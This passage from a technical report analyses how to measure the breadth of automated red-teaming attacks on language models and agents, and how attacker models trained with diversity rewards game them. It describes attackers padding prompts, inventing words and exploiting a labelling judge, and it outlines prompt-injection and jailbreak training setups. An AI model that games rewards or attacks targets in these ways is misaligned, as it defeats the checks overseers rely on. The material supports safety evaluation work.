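*STADS* also includes formulas for predicting what further testing would find. In this example, another 200 successes should reveal seven or eight new clusters, and finding 95% of the estimated 42 clusters should take about 350 more. The second prediction is less reliable, because ecologists advise against extrapolating beyond twice the original sample size.

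With only 200 attacks, all these figures are rough. Böhme cites a proof that the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is below 1/n. For n = 200, the typical error is therefore below about 7 percentage points, but that bound is larger than the estimate itself. Chao1 is also sensitive to small changes in the counts. If two of the six doubletons had a third member, the estimated total would rise from 42 to 48.

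### How rewording corrupts the estimate

Suppose the tester's clustering software relies on wording, and 60 attacks from the larger clusters are phrased so unusually that the software puts each in its own cluster. There are now 72 singletons and the estimated total is 522 clusters, although the attacks haven't changed. The estimate now mostly reflects the number of phrasings the attacker hasn't used yet, which has almost no limit and is of little interest.

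| The same attacks, clustered differently | Clusters found | Singletons | Doubletons | Unseen share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original clusters | 30 | 12 | 6 | 6% | 42 |
| 60 rewordings counted as new clusters | 90 | 72 | 6 | 36% | 522 |
| Three singletons moved into large clusters | 27 | 9 | 6 | 4.5% | 34 |
| Ten broad categories, all with many attacks | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 10 |
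| Only one attack kept from each original cluster | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 465 |

The third row assumes that a tester reads the 12 singletons, which takes a few minutes, and finds that three are rewordings of common attacks. This correction lowers the estimated total from 42 to 34. Very broad categories cause the opposite error, because they leave no singletons and the set then appears complete.

The last row shows the problem with removing duplicates before making the estimate. Repeated attacks make a set less diverse, but the estimate depends on how often each kind recurs. A method like Rainbow Teaming, which keeps one prompt per cell of a grid, discards that information. A tester using these formulas has to keep the full log of successful attacks.

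### What else the estimate assumes

The estimate requires independent draws, but many attackers write variations on attacks that have already worked. If an attacker follows every success with four successful variants, no cluster has fewer than five members. With no singletons, the estimated unseen share is 0%, even if the attacker has hardly begun to explore. Counting each family of variants as one draw would reduce this error.

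The attacker's chance of producing each kind of attack must also stay about the same. Suppose the attacker in the example collapses onto its most common cluster and produces 800 more successes there. The estimated unseen share falls from 6% to 12/1,000, or 1.2%. That is reasonable for the collapsed attacker, which will rarely find anything new, but the target has as many weaknesses as before. Tava's attackers changed in this way during training, so the formulas would better suit attacks sampled from a single saved version of an attacker.

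Böhme tested the effect of instability with AFL, a fuzzer that keeps inputs reaching new code and generates variations on them. In a week-long test of an image library, AFL had found 4,944 paths after 12 hours, with 447 singletons and 70 doubletons, and the Chao1 estimate of the total was about 6,370. After 24 hours the estimate had dropped to about 5,200, which was too low, because AFL had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week. The 12-hour estimate was probably too high.

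In a larger experiment, AFL ran on six programs, ten times each, for 100 hours. For four of the programs, the average estimate of the total came within 10% of the reference value in the first 12 hours. But the reference value was the same runs' estimate at 100 hours, so the error had to shrink as the runs approached that point. AFL also tested one program for 800 hours, which provides a better check. The estimate after 100 hours implied about 11,600 paths, and the runs went on to find an average of 10,846.

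The estimated percentage of paths found can be misleading. For another program, the average number of paths found rose from 1,356 to 1,444 between 48 and 100 hours, but the estimated percentage fell from 93% to 89% because the estimated total rose faster.

Even a good estimate covers only the attacks this attacker could find. Böhme compares the problem to a net that misses species smaller than its mesh. If an attacker writes only in English, its singletons carry no information about attacks in Welsh. The estimate also leaves out attacks whose harms the judge never recognises, because they are never counted as successes. A low unseen share is a reason to stop using that attacker on that target, and perhaps to try a different one, but it isn't evidence that the target has few weaknesses left.

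*STADS* also uses the unseen share when testing has found no crashes. Every crash must belong to a species that the fuzzer hasn't found, so the true unseen share is an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash. A tester whose attacks have all failed could cluster the failures and make the same argument, but the estimated limit can be too low. If 1,000 failed attacks fall into 20 large clusters, there are no singletons and the estimated risk is zero. Yet if one attack in 1,000 succeeds on average, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 attacks will all fail.

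### From software to machine learning

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) adapts the Good–Turing idea to the data used to train and test machine-learning systems. It divides the situations a system may meet into states, such as combinations of a person's activity and sensor angle. Its measure is the share of real-world cases that belong to states with fewer than τ examples in the data. When τ is 1, this is the unseen share. A higher τ might suit a developer who needs several examples of each kind of attack to train a defence. In the example of 200 attacks, 12% of the successes belong to clusters with fewer than three members.

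*Blind-Spot Mass* reports an experiment in which each refinement of the states increased the share of cases in poorly covered states, though the data stayed the same. The data were 1,533 short recordings from wearable motion sensors. Sorting them by activity gave 14 states, adding the sensor's angle gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. Finer states may be justified if the system behaves differently in them.

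However, the published results do not test the Good–Turing estimate. Pal and colleagues took each state's probability to be its share of the recordings, so any state without recordings has a probability of zero, and the unseen share would be zero for every dataset. They report that about 95% of cases, in both sensor data and hospital admissions, belonged to states with fewer than five examples. That figure describes how thinly the data cover the states they include and does not measure the unseen share.

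Neither *STADS* nor *Blind-Spot Mass* tests these estimates on attacks against language models, so applying them to such attacks relies on analogy. But a tester can check the predictions against new attacks. If the next 200 successful attacks in the example reveal 20 new clusters instead of seven or eight, at least one of the assumptions is probably wrong.

### Coverage inside the target

Programmers often check their tests by recording which lines of code the tests run. Neuron coverage applies the same idea to neural networks. In its simplest form, it is the share of a network's neurons (its basic computing units) that at least one test input activates above some threshold. A drawback for attack sets is that adding cake recipes can raise coverage, because a recipe activates different neurons from a question about locks.

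Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, try to measure only the activity that is relevant to safety. They set three requirements for a coverage score. Rephrasing a prompt should not raise it, and neither should adding harmless prompts, which they call invalid inputs. Adding jailbreaks, meaning attacks that get past the target's safeguards, should raise it more than adding ordinary harmful prompts does. Their method has four steps:

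1. Collect a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the harm categories of interest.
2. Run these prompts through the target and record its hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes internally while processing a text. The team used four of the middle layers and averaged the final scores.
3. Find the principal components of the hidden states, which are the directions along which they vary most. The team kept 64 and treated each as a safety concept.
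4. For every prompt in the test set, subtract the average calibration state from the prompt's hidden state and measure how far the result extends along each component. This is the prompt's activation of that component.

Six criteria then turn the activations into coverage scores. The last three measure coverage of combinations of components, using 32 groups of calibration prompts.

| Criterion | What it measures |
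|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | Share of components that at least one prompt activates above a threshold |
| Top-k feature coverage | Share of components that are among the two strongest for at least one prompt |
| Feature intensity coverage | Share of activation levels reached, with ten levels for each component |
| Semantic cluster coverage | Share of the 32 groups that are the nearest group for at least one prompt |
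| Pairwise concept coverage | Share of pairs of components that a single prompt activates together |
| Cluster boundary coverage | Share of groups with at least one prompt that is nearest to that group but far from its centre |

Adding a prompt never lowers any of these scores, so a fair test must compare additions of the same size. Wei and colleagues started with a set of harmful prompts and added equal numbers of four kinds of prompt. They used two public collections, SorryBench and ORBench-Toxic, and three models of about 7 billion parameters. The table shows the average change in the six RACC criteria and in five versions of neuron coverage.

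| Prompts added | SorryBench: RACC | SorryBench: neuron | ORBench-Toxic: RACC | ORBench-Toxic: neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Rephrased prompts | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

RACC handles harmless prompts well because they hardly raise its scores, whereas they raise neuron coverage more than anything else does. When harmless prompts replaced some of the original ones, RACC fell by 5% on SorryBench and 10% on ORBench-Toxic, while neuron coverage rose by 17% and 30%, respectively.

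It handles rewording less well. On ORBench-Toxic, rephrased prompts raised the average 61% as much as new prompts did, and they raised top-k feature coverage slightly more than new prompts did (15.4%, against 15.2%). Hidden states are a kind of embedding, so it isn't surprising that they also change with the wording.

The evidence on jailbreaks is inconsistent. In the main experiment, they score highest on average, but they tie with ordinary new prompts for one of the models, Vicuna, on SorryBench, at 7.6% each. Another experiment varied the settings of each criterion on Vicuna. At the default settings, ordinary new prompts raised the score more than jailbreaks did in 10 of 12 comparisons, though the paper's text claims the opposite.

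A different experiment, more relevant to testers interested in breadth, used sets of 100 prompts that spanned two, five or ten of ORBench-Toxic's harm categories. The average RACC score was 21% higher for five categories than for two, and 52% higher for ten. Neuron coverage was 4% lower for five categories than for two, and 1% higher for ten.

### What the calibration set leaves out

RACC still depends on a list, because the calibration prompts define the space it measures. In one experiment, Wei and colleagues calibrated the scores on two harm categories and then tested sets of 100 prompts. Compared with sets drawn from the same two categories, average coverage was 10% lower when only one category matched and 25% lower when neither did. They present this as evidence that RACC responds to the intended concepts. It also means that a test set can score lower because it includes harms that the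 calibration set lacks. A high score is evidence that the test set is about as broad as the calibration set, but it doesn't show what the calibration set is missing.

Calling the components "safety concepts" is also an interpretation. Principal components capture whatever differs most between harmful prompts, which may include subject, phrasing or length. Some of the leading components seem to match recognisable harms, such as deception or weapons. But in one test, the prompt that most increased pairwise concept coverage was an apparently harmless question about protecting user data from hackers.

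The calibration set can be small, but ten prompts were too few. With ten, jailbreaks raised the average score by only 0.7%, compared with 1.7% for ordinary new prompts. Some loss of detail was inevitable, because ten prompts can define at most nine components. With 20 prompts, most of the expected differences returned.

The method also requires white-box access to the target's hidden states, so outside testers cannot use it on closed models. The largest model in the experiments had 13 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to much larger ones.

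RACC currently looks more useful for choosing prompts than for certifying that a set is complete. In one trial, half of the candidate prompts were useful and the other half were rephrasings or harmless requests. Selecting half of the pool by average RACC score produced sets in which 70% of the prompts were useful on SorryBench and 67% on ORBench-Toxic. Selecting by neuron coverage gave 25% and 38%, worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

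### Tool coverage for agents

Testing an agent has one advantage: its developer usually has a complete list of the tools it can use. Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *X-AgentRed*, define tool coverage as:

tool coverage = (different tools the agent used in at least one test) / (all tools on the list)

Jung and colleagues simulated 30 services, including email, calendars and payments, with a total of 914 tools. Because this total is known, a tester can name every tool the tests have missed instead of estimating how many there are. The researchers looked for ordinary user requests that led an agent to cause harm. Their system links two tools if the effect of one can supply something the other needs, such as a document to share. It then works backwards along these links from a tool that could do damage, and builds a scenario around the resulting path.

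They compared it with two methods that let a language model choose the tools. STAC combines tool calls that look harmless individually, and TRACE splits a harmful task into smaller parts. The figures are averages over four agents, with 250 scenarios for each.

| Method | Tool coverage | Scenarios that ended in harm | Tool calls per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X-AgentRed* | 41.5% | 19.2% | 23.2 |
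| STAC | 13.9% | 10.5% | 7.8 |
| TRACE | 23.7% | 2.7% | 3.3 |

Broad coverage doesn't guarantee success. TRACE used more of the tools than STAC but caused harm only about a quarter as often. Some of *X-AgentRed*'s lead in coverage probably comes from its longer scenarios, since an agent that makes more calls has more chances to use a new tool. *X-AgentRed* ran each method only once per agent, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

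The formula counts a tool even if the attack failed or the tool had nothing to do with the harm. *ASPIRE* counted only the tools that its attacks exploited, so its figures aren't comparable with these. A developer would probably want both numbers, to distinguish tools that no test has used from tools that the agent has used without harm, which may be safe or may only have appeared in undemanding tests.

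A test set that used every tool would still leave most combinations of tools untested, and *X-AgentRed* looks for harms that arise from combinations. Its map contains 29,367 links between tools. At 23.2 calls per scenario, 250 scenarios contain about 5,550 pairs of consecutive calls. Even if every pair followed a different link, the tests would cover only 19% of the links. A new combination also may not reveal a new weakness. Jung and colleagues note that their measures capture variety of structure, "not distinct causal failure mechanisms".

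## When the attack generator is rewarded for diversity

Besides using diversity scores to measure existing attacks, developers can include them in the reward that trains an attacker, usually to stop it from repeating the first attack that works. A high score is then weaker evidence of diversity, because the attacker was trained to raise it.

Suppose an attacker's reward is its probability of success plus the Jaccard distance from its previous attack. The previous attack was prompt A padded with ten irrelevant words, which succeeds 90% of the time. If the attacker swaps the padding for ten new words, the distance is 0.77 and the reward is 0.90 + 0.77 = 1.67. A new tactic that shares no words with the previous attack gets the full 1.00 for distance, but if it succeeds only 20% of the time at first, its reward is 1.20. Training reinforces whatever gets the higher reward, so the attacker learns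 to swap the padding.

Repeating a prompt can sometimes raise a score more easily than padding. Hong and colleagues tested an earlier method that rewards an attacker when the target's replies are varied. A target that words its replies differently each time will give varied replies to a single prompt, so the method does little to reward new prompts. Seven of the nine sample prompts from this method were the same crude question.

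### The curiosity reward

Hong and colleagues' own method takes an idea from research on game-playing programs, which explore better if they earn something extra for reaching unfamiliar situations. Here the unfamiliar situation is an attack unlike the earlier ones. The attacker receives a piece of text z and writes an attack x, the target replies with y, and training maximises the average of:

R(y) − β · KL − λ_E · log π(x|z) + λ₁ · B_words(x) + λ₂ · B_embedding(x)

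| Term | What raises the reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| R(y) | A reply that the judge rates as more toxic | 1 |
| −β · KL | Staying close to the model the attacker started from | 0.001 |
| −λ_E · log π(x\|z), the entropy bonus | Text to which the attacker itself gave a low probability | 0.01 |
| B_words | Sharing fewer n-grams with earlier attacks, measured by self-BLEU | 1 |
| B_embedding | Lower cosine similarity to earlier attacks | 1 |

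The first two terms are the reward that Perez and colleagues used. The entropy bonus makes the attacker's choices more random but doesn't depend on its earlier attacks, so the attacker could keep earning the bonus by choosing at random among the same few attacks. The last two terms depend on those earlier attacks and give less reward for an attack the attacker has used before.

Implemented as printed, the embedding term adds up the similarities to all earlier attacks. But Hong and colleagues say that the term has the same range as R, which is possible only if they averaged the similarities. With these weights, the two novelty terms together can change the reward by up to twice as much as success can.

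In the main experiment, the attacker saw the first four words of a film review and added a few more, and the target continued the text. Both were versions of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. Across 100,000 attacks, the curious attacker drew about as many toxic replies as one trained only for success, and its attacks scored higher for diversity on both self-BLEU and embedding distance. When the targets were models trained to follow instructions, it also drew more toxic replies than the other methods.

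Both diversity scores predictably rose, because the reward included versions of both. The results with some reward terms removed are more informative. The entropy bonus alone raised embedding diversity slightly and left self-BLEU unchanged. Adding only the self-BLEU reward raised both scores. Raising the temperature to 2.0 without any novelty reward gave less diversity than the curious attacker had at 0.7. So, at least by these measures, rewarding attacks for differing from past ones increases diversity more than adding randomness does. Nobody labelled the attacks by tactic or harm category.

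### Unnatural text

A string of random letters shares no n-grams with anything, so it earns the maximum reward for new wording, and the entropy bonus also favours improbable text. These rewards could therefore push the curious attacker towards gibberish. In the instruction-following experiments, Hong and colleagues subtracted a classifier's estimate of the probability that the attack was gibberish from the reward. But they applied the same penalty to the attacker trained only for success, and their stated reason was that real users write natural instructions. They left the penalty out of the film-review experiment, where they relied on the KL term to keep the text natural. They don't report an instruction-following run without the penalty, so their results don't show whether the curious attacker needed it.

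Later samples suggest that the penalty doesn't fully close the loophole. Zhao and colleagues retrained the curious attacker with a gibberish penalty as a comparison for their own method. Eight of the ten sample attacks they print are questions that begin with "Are" or "Were", mostly about whether some group is dishonest or otherwise bad. The wording of the ten samples is often strange, with invented words such as "dishonestantically" and "mosquitoflykiller" and, in several samples, ordinary words joined by hyphens. An invented word isn't in any existing n-gram list, so it raises the word-based reward without changing what the attack asks for. Ten samples picked for illustration are weak evidence of how often this happens, but the reward would encourage it.

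### Novelty rewards that stop working

The embedding term has a different weakness, which Zhao and colleagues call stagnation. One more attack barely changes an average taken over a long history, so during training the attacker can find an attack far from everything in its history and keep repeating it.

Suppose the attacker has written t attacks and finds a new one at an average distance of 0.8 from them. After r copies of the new attack, the average distance for the next copy is:

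0.8 × t / (t + r)

If t is 100,000, the attacker can make 100,000 copies before this falls to 0.4. Copying fails sooner on the word-based term, because an exact copy fully matches an earlier attack and immediately loses the whole reward. An attacker that earns both rewards will therefore probably do best by finding one unusual idea and rewording it. The samples with invented words look much like the result of that strategy.

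DiveR-CT, a method from Zhao and colleagues, makes two changes. It measures novelty against the 16 nearest neighbours, as described earlier. It also stops rewarding extra toxicity once the judge's average score passes a threshold, so the attacker can be optimised for diversity. If the average drops below the threshold, the weight on toxicity rises until the average recovers.

Three attackers, trained to test the first change, differed only in how many earlier attacks were used to compute the novelty reward. Their success rates were all between 0.68 and 0.69.

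| Novelty measured against | 1 − self-BLEU | N-gram Vendi | Mean cosine distance | Embedding Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier attacks | 0.792 | 0.896 | 0.411 | 0.117 |
| The 16 nearest | 0.834 | 0.964 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| The single nearest | 0.837 | 0.899 | 0.388 | 0.113 |

The attacker rewarded for its average distance from the whole history had the highest mean distance but did worse than the 16-neighbour version on every other measure. One would expect this if training raises the rewarded score specifically rather than diversity in general. But the differences are small, and with three runs per version, some could be chance. If stagnation were as damaging as the theory suggests, the results in the first row would probably be much worse.

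The flexible weight on success seems to matter more when the target is hard to attack, because novelty is then easier to achieve than success. Against chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, the curious attacker with its usual fixed weights stayed diverse but succeeded much less often.

The best evidence that DiveR-CT's extra diversity is useful comes from a test that used no diversity score. Zhao and colleagues took the successful attacks of three attackers, paired them with refusals, and trained the target separately on each collection, mixed with ordinary instructions. They then tested the trained targets on public attack benchmarks. The targets trained on DiveR-CT's attacks were the most robust, followed by those trained on the curious attacker's, and then those trained on attacks optimised only for success. This supports the argument that narrow attack sets make poor training data. However,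 the target was a small GPT-2 model, and the collections differed in more than diversity, since DiveR-CT's attacks were, for example, slightly longer.

### OpenAI's attempt, and the padding it produced

In December 2024, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI tried to reward variety of goals and variety of tactics separately. They trained attacker models, which were about the size of GPT-3.5 and had no safety training, against GPT-4 Turbo. They started from a public dataset of requests that people had written to provoke unsafe replies. A language model turned each request into a goal and a criterion for judging the reply, such as whether it "explains in detail how to embezzle money". This gave 5,000 goals for training and 654 for testing.

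The attacker received a goal with an example request and made several attempts at it, five in training and ten in testing. After each attempt, an automatic message stated whether the attack had succeeded and whether it was too similar to earlier ones. The reward was a product of four factors:

| Factor | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Success | The average of two ratings of the reply: a moderation classifier's highest score for any kind of harm, and a language model's estimate that the reply meets the criterion |
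| Similarity to the example (first attempt only) | An embedding close to that of the example request |
| Diversity (later attempts only) | A low similarity to the closest earlier attempt at the same goal |
| Length | A short attack |

The last factor is there because the attacker had been adding arbitrary text as an easy way to increase diversity. Beutel and colleagues objected that the padded attacks were not meaningfully different. They also considered short, simple attacks more valuable because real people are more likely to come across them.

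The penalty is mild. The factor is about 1 for attacks up to a length of 100 (the paper gives no unit), 0.75 at 150, and 0.50 at 200. It never falls below 0.50, because factors close to zero disrupted training. An attack of length 200 can therefore grow to 2,000 without a larger penalty, and padding still increases the total reward if it more than doubles the rest of the reward.

Beutel and colleagues applied the penalty in all the training runs they report, including those of the rival methods, so there is no unpenalised run to compare. One sample from their second task suggests that some padding survived. In that task, the attacker hid harmless instructions, such as a request to name the capital of Australia, in material that the target would read. On its tenth attempt, the version trained for varied style produced nearly the same request as on its first, with "let's flex this A!!" added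 to the end.

### Separating style from goal

Even with thousands of goals, the attacker used few tactics, as its satirical newspaper columns showed. To reward variety of tactic, the team tried to remove the goal from each embedding before comparing attacks:

1. Compute embeddings for the example requests of all the goals in the current batch.
2. Find every direction that can be made by combining those embeddings. Together these form the "goal subspace".
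3. Subtract from each attack's embedding the part that lies in the goal subspace. The remainder is its style embedding.
4. Calculate the diversity reward as one minus the highest cosine similarity between the new attack's style embedding and those of the earlier attempts.

Suppose, as an idealised case, that each attack's embedding has a component of 0.8 for its goal and 0.6 for everything else, and that the directions for different goals, tactics and pieces of padding are all unrelated.

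| Two attacks with | Ordinary cosine distance | Distance between style embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Different goals, same tactic | 0.64 | 0 |
| Same goal, different tactics | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Same goal, no tactic, different padding | 0.36 | 1.00 |

With the subtraction, the newspaper columns no longer count as different just because they have different victims. But the style embedding still contains everything that the example requests don't, including padding. In this simplified case, new padding is rewarded as much as a new tactic, so the method depends on the length penalty, or on something else, to discourage padding.

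### The results on jailbreaks

The table shows averages over ten attempts per goal. The first three numeric columns come from three training runs of each method except the untrained attacker, and the last column shows the share of attacks whose replies met the criterion for the stated goal.

| Attacker | Diversity | Style diversity | Success by moderation classifier | Success on stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
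| Untrained, with one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 | Not reported |
| Trained only for success | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Curiosity | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Goal and example rewards, no diversity reward | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| The same, with ordinary diversity reward | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| The same, with style diversity reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.03 |

The new methods have high success rates, as measured by the moderation classifier, and produce much more diverse attacks than training for success alone. The style reward gives the highest style diversity of any trained attacker, but it was bound to raise that score because the reward and the measure are the same calculation. Beutel and colleagues did not have anyone label the tactics, which would have been an independent check.

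The curious attacker scored four times as high on both diversity measures as the attacker trained only for success. But when the team read its attacks, they found them "fairly uniform to the human eye". The comparison is weakened by the fact that the team's version kept only the last ten batches of attacks in memory, its success rate varied enormously between runs, and the team judged uniformity by reading samples themselves. Still, anyone who had seen only the scores would have reported a clear improvement. Because the memory was so short, a long, stagnant history can't fully explain the uniformity.

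The last column shows the most serious problem. With either diversity reward, the moderation classifier flagged around four in five replies or more, but only 3% of attacks obtained the requested content. The attacker had mostly learned to elicit some unsafe reply, whatever the goal. A developer who sorted these successes by the attacker's assigned goals would report a wide range of harms that the replies don't contain. Some of the gap may come from the criteria, which require detail, but they were no stricter for these methods than for the one that scored 0.15.

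Beutel and colleagues say the gap arose because the attacker had trouble satisfying both success ratings and largely ignored the criterion. It could do this because they averaged the two ratings within the success factor, although they multiplied the four factors to keep the attacker from neglecting any of them. An attacker that fully satisfied the moderation classifier but didn't meet the criterion at all still had a success factor of 0.5. Beutel and colleagues mention that the two ratings could be multiplied too, but don't report a run that did this.

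In the task with hidden instructions, the criterion was the only measure of success, and trained attackers met it in 32% to 42% of attempts. This fits the explanation, but the goals in that task were harmless, so the target may have been more willing to comply.

In a comparison that removed individual rewards on the jailbreak task, rewarding similarity to the example surprisingly increased diversity a good deal, whereas rewarding the stated goal without the example reward did little. Varied examples evidently kept the attacks different from one another even when the attacker neglected the goals. Some of that difference may be only in wording, since in the hidden-instruction task the attacker with these rewards stayed close to the example's text and barely changed its attack from one attempt to the next. Each version in the comparison was run only once.

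### Rewarding the number of approaches

None of these experiments shows how the number of distinct tactics changes as training raises a text score. The closest evidence comes from mathematics, where Lee, Kim and colleagues, who compared text scores with solution methods earlier in this report, also trained models on diversity rewards. They sampled 16 correct solutions to each problem and had GPT-5.2 count the different approaches. The table gives the average count after 100 training steps for models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

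| Training reward | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| Correct answers only | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| Correct answers and varied embeddings | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| Correct answers and varied wording | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Correct answers and varied equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |

Both models used fewer approaches when rewarded for varied wording than when rewarded for correctness alone. The text score rose as intended between steps 25 and 100, but 80.6% of the gain came from pairs of solutions that used the same approach.

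That percentage is less striking than it sounds, because most pairs share an approach when there are only about one and a half approaches per 16 solutions. If 80% of pairs share an approach and every pair becomes more different by the same amount, those pairs will account for 80% of the gain. The stronger evidence is that the number of approaches fell while the text score rose.

An obvious response is to reward the number of approaches directly. Lee, Kim and colleagues tried this when they trained the smaller model, using a cheaper language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as the judge. The judge sorted the correct solutions to each problem into groups, and each solution in a group of n earned a diversity reward of 1/√n. Sixteen solutions therefore earn a total of 4 if they are all in one group, and 8 if they are split into four groups of four. The total also doubles if the judge mistakes four presentations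 of one approach for four different approaches.

| Training reward | Approaches, by the training judge | Approaches, by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Correct answers only | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Correct answers and 1/√n | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| Correct answers and a smoothed version of 1/√n | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| Correct answers and 1/n | 1.71 | 1.49 |

With the 1/√n reward, diversity fell by 18% according to the training judge and by 38% according to GPT-5.2, a held-out judge that played no part in the training. The training judge was misleading about the smoothed version of the reward, which produced 5% more approaches than training for correct answers alone by that judge's count, but 16% fewer by the held-out judge's count.

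GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than the training judge before training and after training on correct answers alone, but fewer after training on any of the three diversity rewards. With the 1/√n reward, this reversal happened within the first few steps. Lee, Kim and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that only the training judge counted as different. GPT-5.2 could have its own biases, but the team reached the same conclusions with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge.

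This experiment covers one small model and one subject, and nobody has repeated it with attacks. Tactics may be easier or harder to tell apart than approaches to a maths problem. But attackers trained on tactic labels from a language model could exploit those labels in the same way, and a developer who measures the result with the same labelling model wouldn't notice.

### Randomness at the wrong level

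A simpler remedy is to keep the attacker's choice of words random, in the hope that it will keep trying different tactics. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of doing this. Its method, AdvGRPO, has the attacker write a group of attacks for each goal and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GPT-4.1 judges whether the reply is harmful and on topic and whether the attack is coherent and faithful to its goal. The strongest attacker used up to five conversation turns and reached success rates of 90% and 91% on two standard benchmarks, according to a separate classifier.

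Those attacks achieved their goals, unlike most of OpenAI's, but the attacker settled on a narrow set of framings because its reward did not favour varied tactics. An entropy bonus that adjusts itself during training improved diversity slightly but was hard to tune. A second technique kept the randomness of individual tokens steady but did not change the dominant strategy.

An attacker that chooses evenly among eight tactics gains three bits of entropy. One that always uses the same tactic but makes ten independent choices between two equally likely synonyms gains ten bits. An entropy bonus therefore rewards varying the synonyms more than three times as much, and doing so is also less likely to make the attack fail. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rewarding new strategies instead or giving the attacker several different sets of instructions during training. Rewarding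 new strategies would require a way to recognise them, and the maths experiment shows how that can fail.

They also suspect that the narrow attacks weakened their defence. A target trained alongside the attacker became much safer overall but still gave harmful replies to about a quarter of the prompts in a collection of well-known jailbreaks. They didn't test whether training against a more varied attacker would help.

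### Which remedies have had a real test

A remedy that works on a finished set of attacks may fail once an attack generator trains against it. A proper test continues the training with the remedy in place and tracks diversity with a metric that isn't part of the reward. Few of the remedies have been tested this way.

| Remedy | Compared with training without it? | Variety checked by something outside the reward? |
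|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | No | Only by reading samples |
| Multiplied rewards | No published comparison | No |
| Reward for the stated goal | Yes, one run per version | No, although a separate goal score exposed the failure |
| Entropy bonus | Yes, in two studies | Yes, with little or no gain |
| Comparison with nearest neighbours | Yes, three runs per version | Partly, by training targets on the attacks |
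| Language-model judge of approaches (maths) | Yes, with three reward formulas | Yes, and variety fell |

The length penalty is still worth having because it has little downside and removes the easiest way to inflate the diversity score, which is to add words. It can't stop an attacker from swapping ten words for ten others, and it would penalise a tactic that needs a long story. A stricter version could compare each attack with others of the same length, so that extra words don't raise the score, but none of these studies tried that.

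Multiplying the rewards for success and novelty makes sense because it favors attacks that do reasonably well on both. If each score runs from 0 to 1, adding them gives 1.0 both to an attack with 0.1 for success and 0.9 for novelty and to one with 0.5 for each. Multiplying them gives the first attack 0.09 and the second 0.25. Beutel and colleagues say they found multiplication the most effective, but they publish no figures for the alternatives. Multiplication also doesn't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. If padding raises novelty from 0.5 to 0.9 and leaves success unchanged, the product rises by 80%.

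Rewards tied to the stated goal seem the most promising way to get varied harms, provided that the attacker can't earn much by ignoring the goal. AdvGRPO's success rates suggest that this condition can be met, but AdvGRPO also shows that these rewards don't produce varied tactics. Rewards based on harm or tactic labels introduce the labelling errors described earlier. Comparing attacks with their nearest neighbours fixes a fault in the calculation, but the distance still comes from an embedding, so rewording changes it.

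A held-out judge lets a developer see this happening, but only if it is used throughout training, and it doesn't prevent any of it. The judge also stops being held out once its verdicts influence the attacker. If a developer trains twenty attackers with different reward weights and keeps the one the judge rates as most varied, the choice favours attackers that happen to exploit that judge's errors, so the final claim about diversity needs another judge.

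## When the automated judge is wrong

Most label scores, and many text scores, count only the attacks that a judge marked as successful. If the judge marks a failed attack as successful, that attack is counted too, and it raises coverage if no other counted attack shares its goal or tactic. Failed attacks also tend to be more varied than successful ones, as in Tava's second study. These mistakes therefore usually make a set look broader than it is.

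### Categories that no attack broke

Suppose a tester tries 50 attacks in each of 20 harm categories, and the target refuses every one. The judge has a false-positive rate of 3%, meaning that it marks 3% of failed attacks as successes. If its errors are independent, the chance that a category gets at least one false success is:

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ = 0.78

About 15.6 of the 20 categories should therefore have at least one false success. No attack worked, but the tester would report a success rate of 3%, which looks reassuringly low, and coverage of 78%. The Chao1 estimate would not reveal the error either. On average, 6.7 categories would have exactly one false success and 5.1 exactly two, which puts the estimated total at about 20 categories.

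More testing makes this worse because false successes accumulate. The table shows the expected number of categories, out of 20, that contain at least one false success.

| False-positive rate | 10 attempts per category | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.3 | 15.6 | 20.0 |
| 1% | 1.9 | 7.9 | 19.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 7.9 |

If the tester counts a category only after two marked successes, the 15.6 falls to 8.9, and requiring three lowers it to 3.8. Real errors are more clustered than this calculation assumes, because a judge tends to fail repeatedly on the same kind of reply. Clustered errors would probably add fewer false categories, but they would also make a second marked success in a category weaker confirmation than the calculation implies.

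Now suppose that 2% of the attacks really succeed and the judge recognises 90% of those (its sensitivity). Of 1,000 attempts, 20 succeed and the judge finds 18. It also marks 3% of the 980 failures, or about 29, as successes. Its precision, the share of reported successes that are real, is 18 out of about 47, or 38%. The reported success rate is 4.7%, more than double the true rate. The judge's errors inflate coverage even more. If all 20 real successes were about fraud, the reported successes would still span about 16 categories instead of one.

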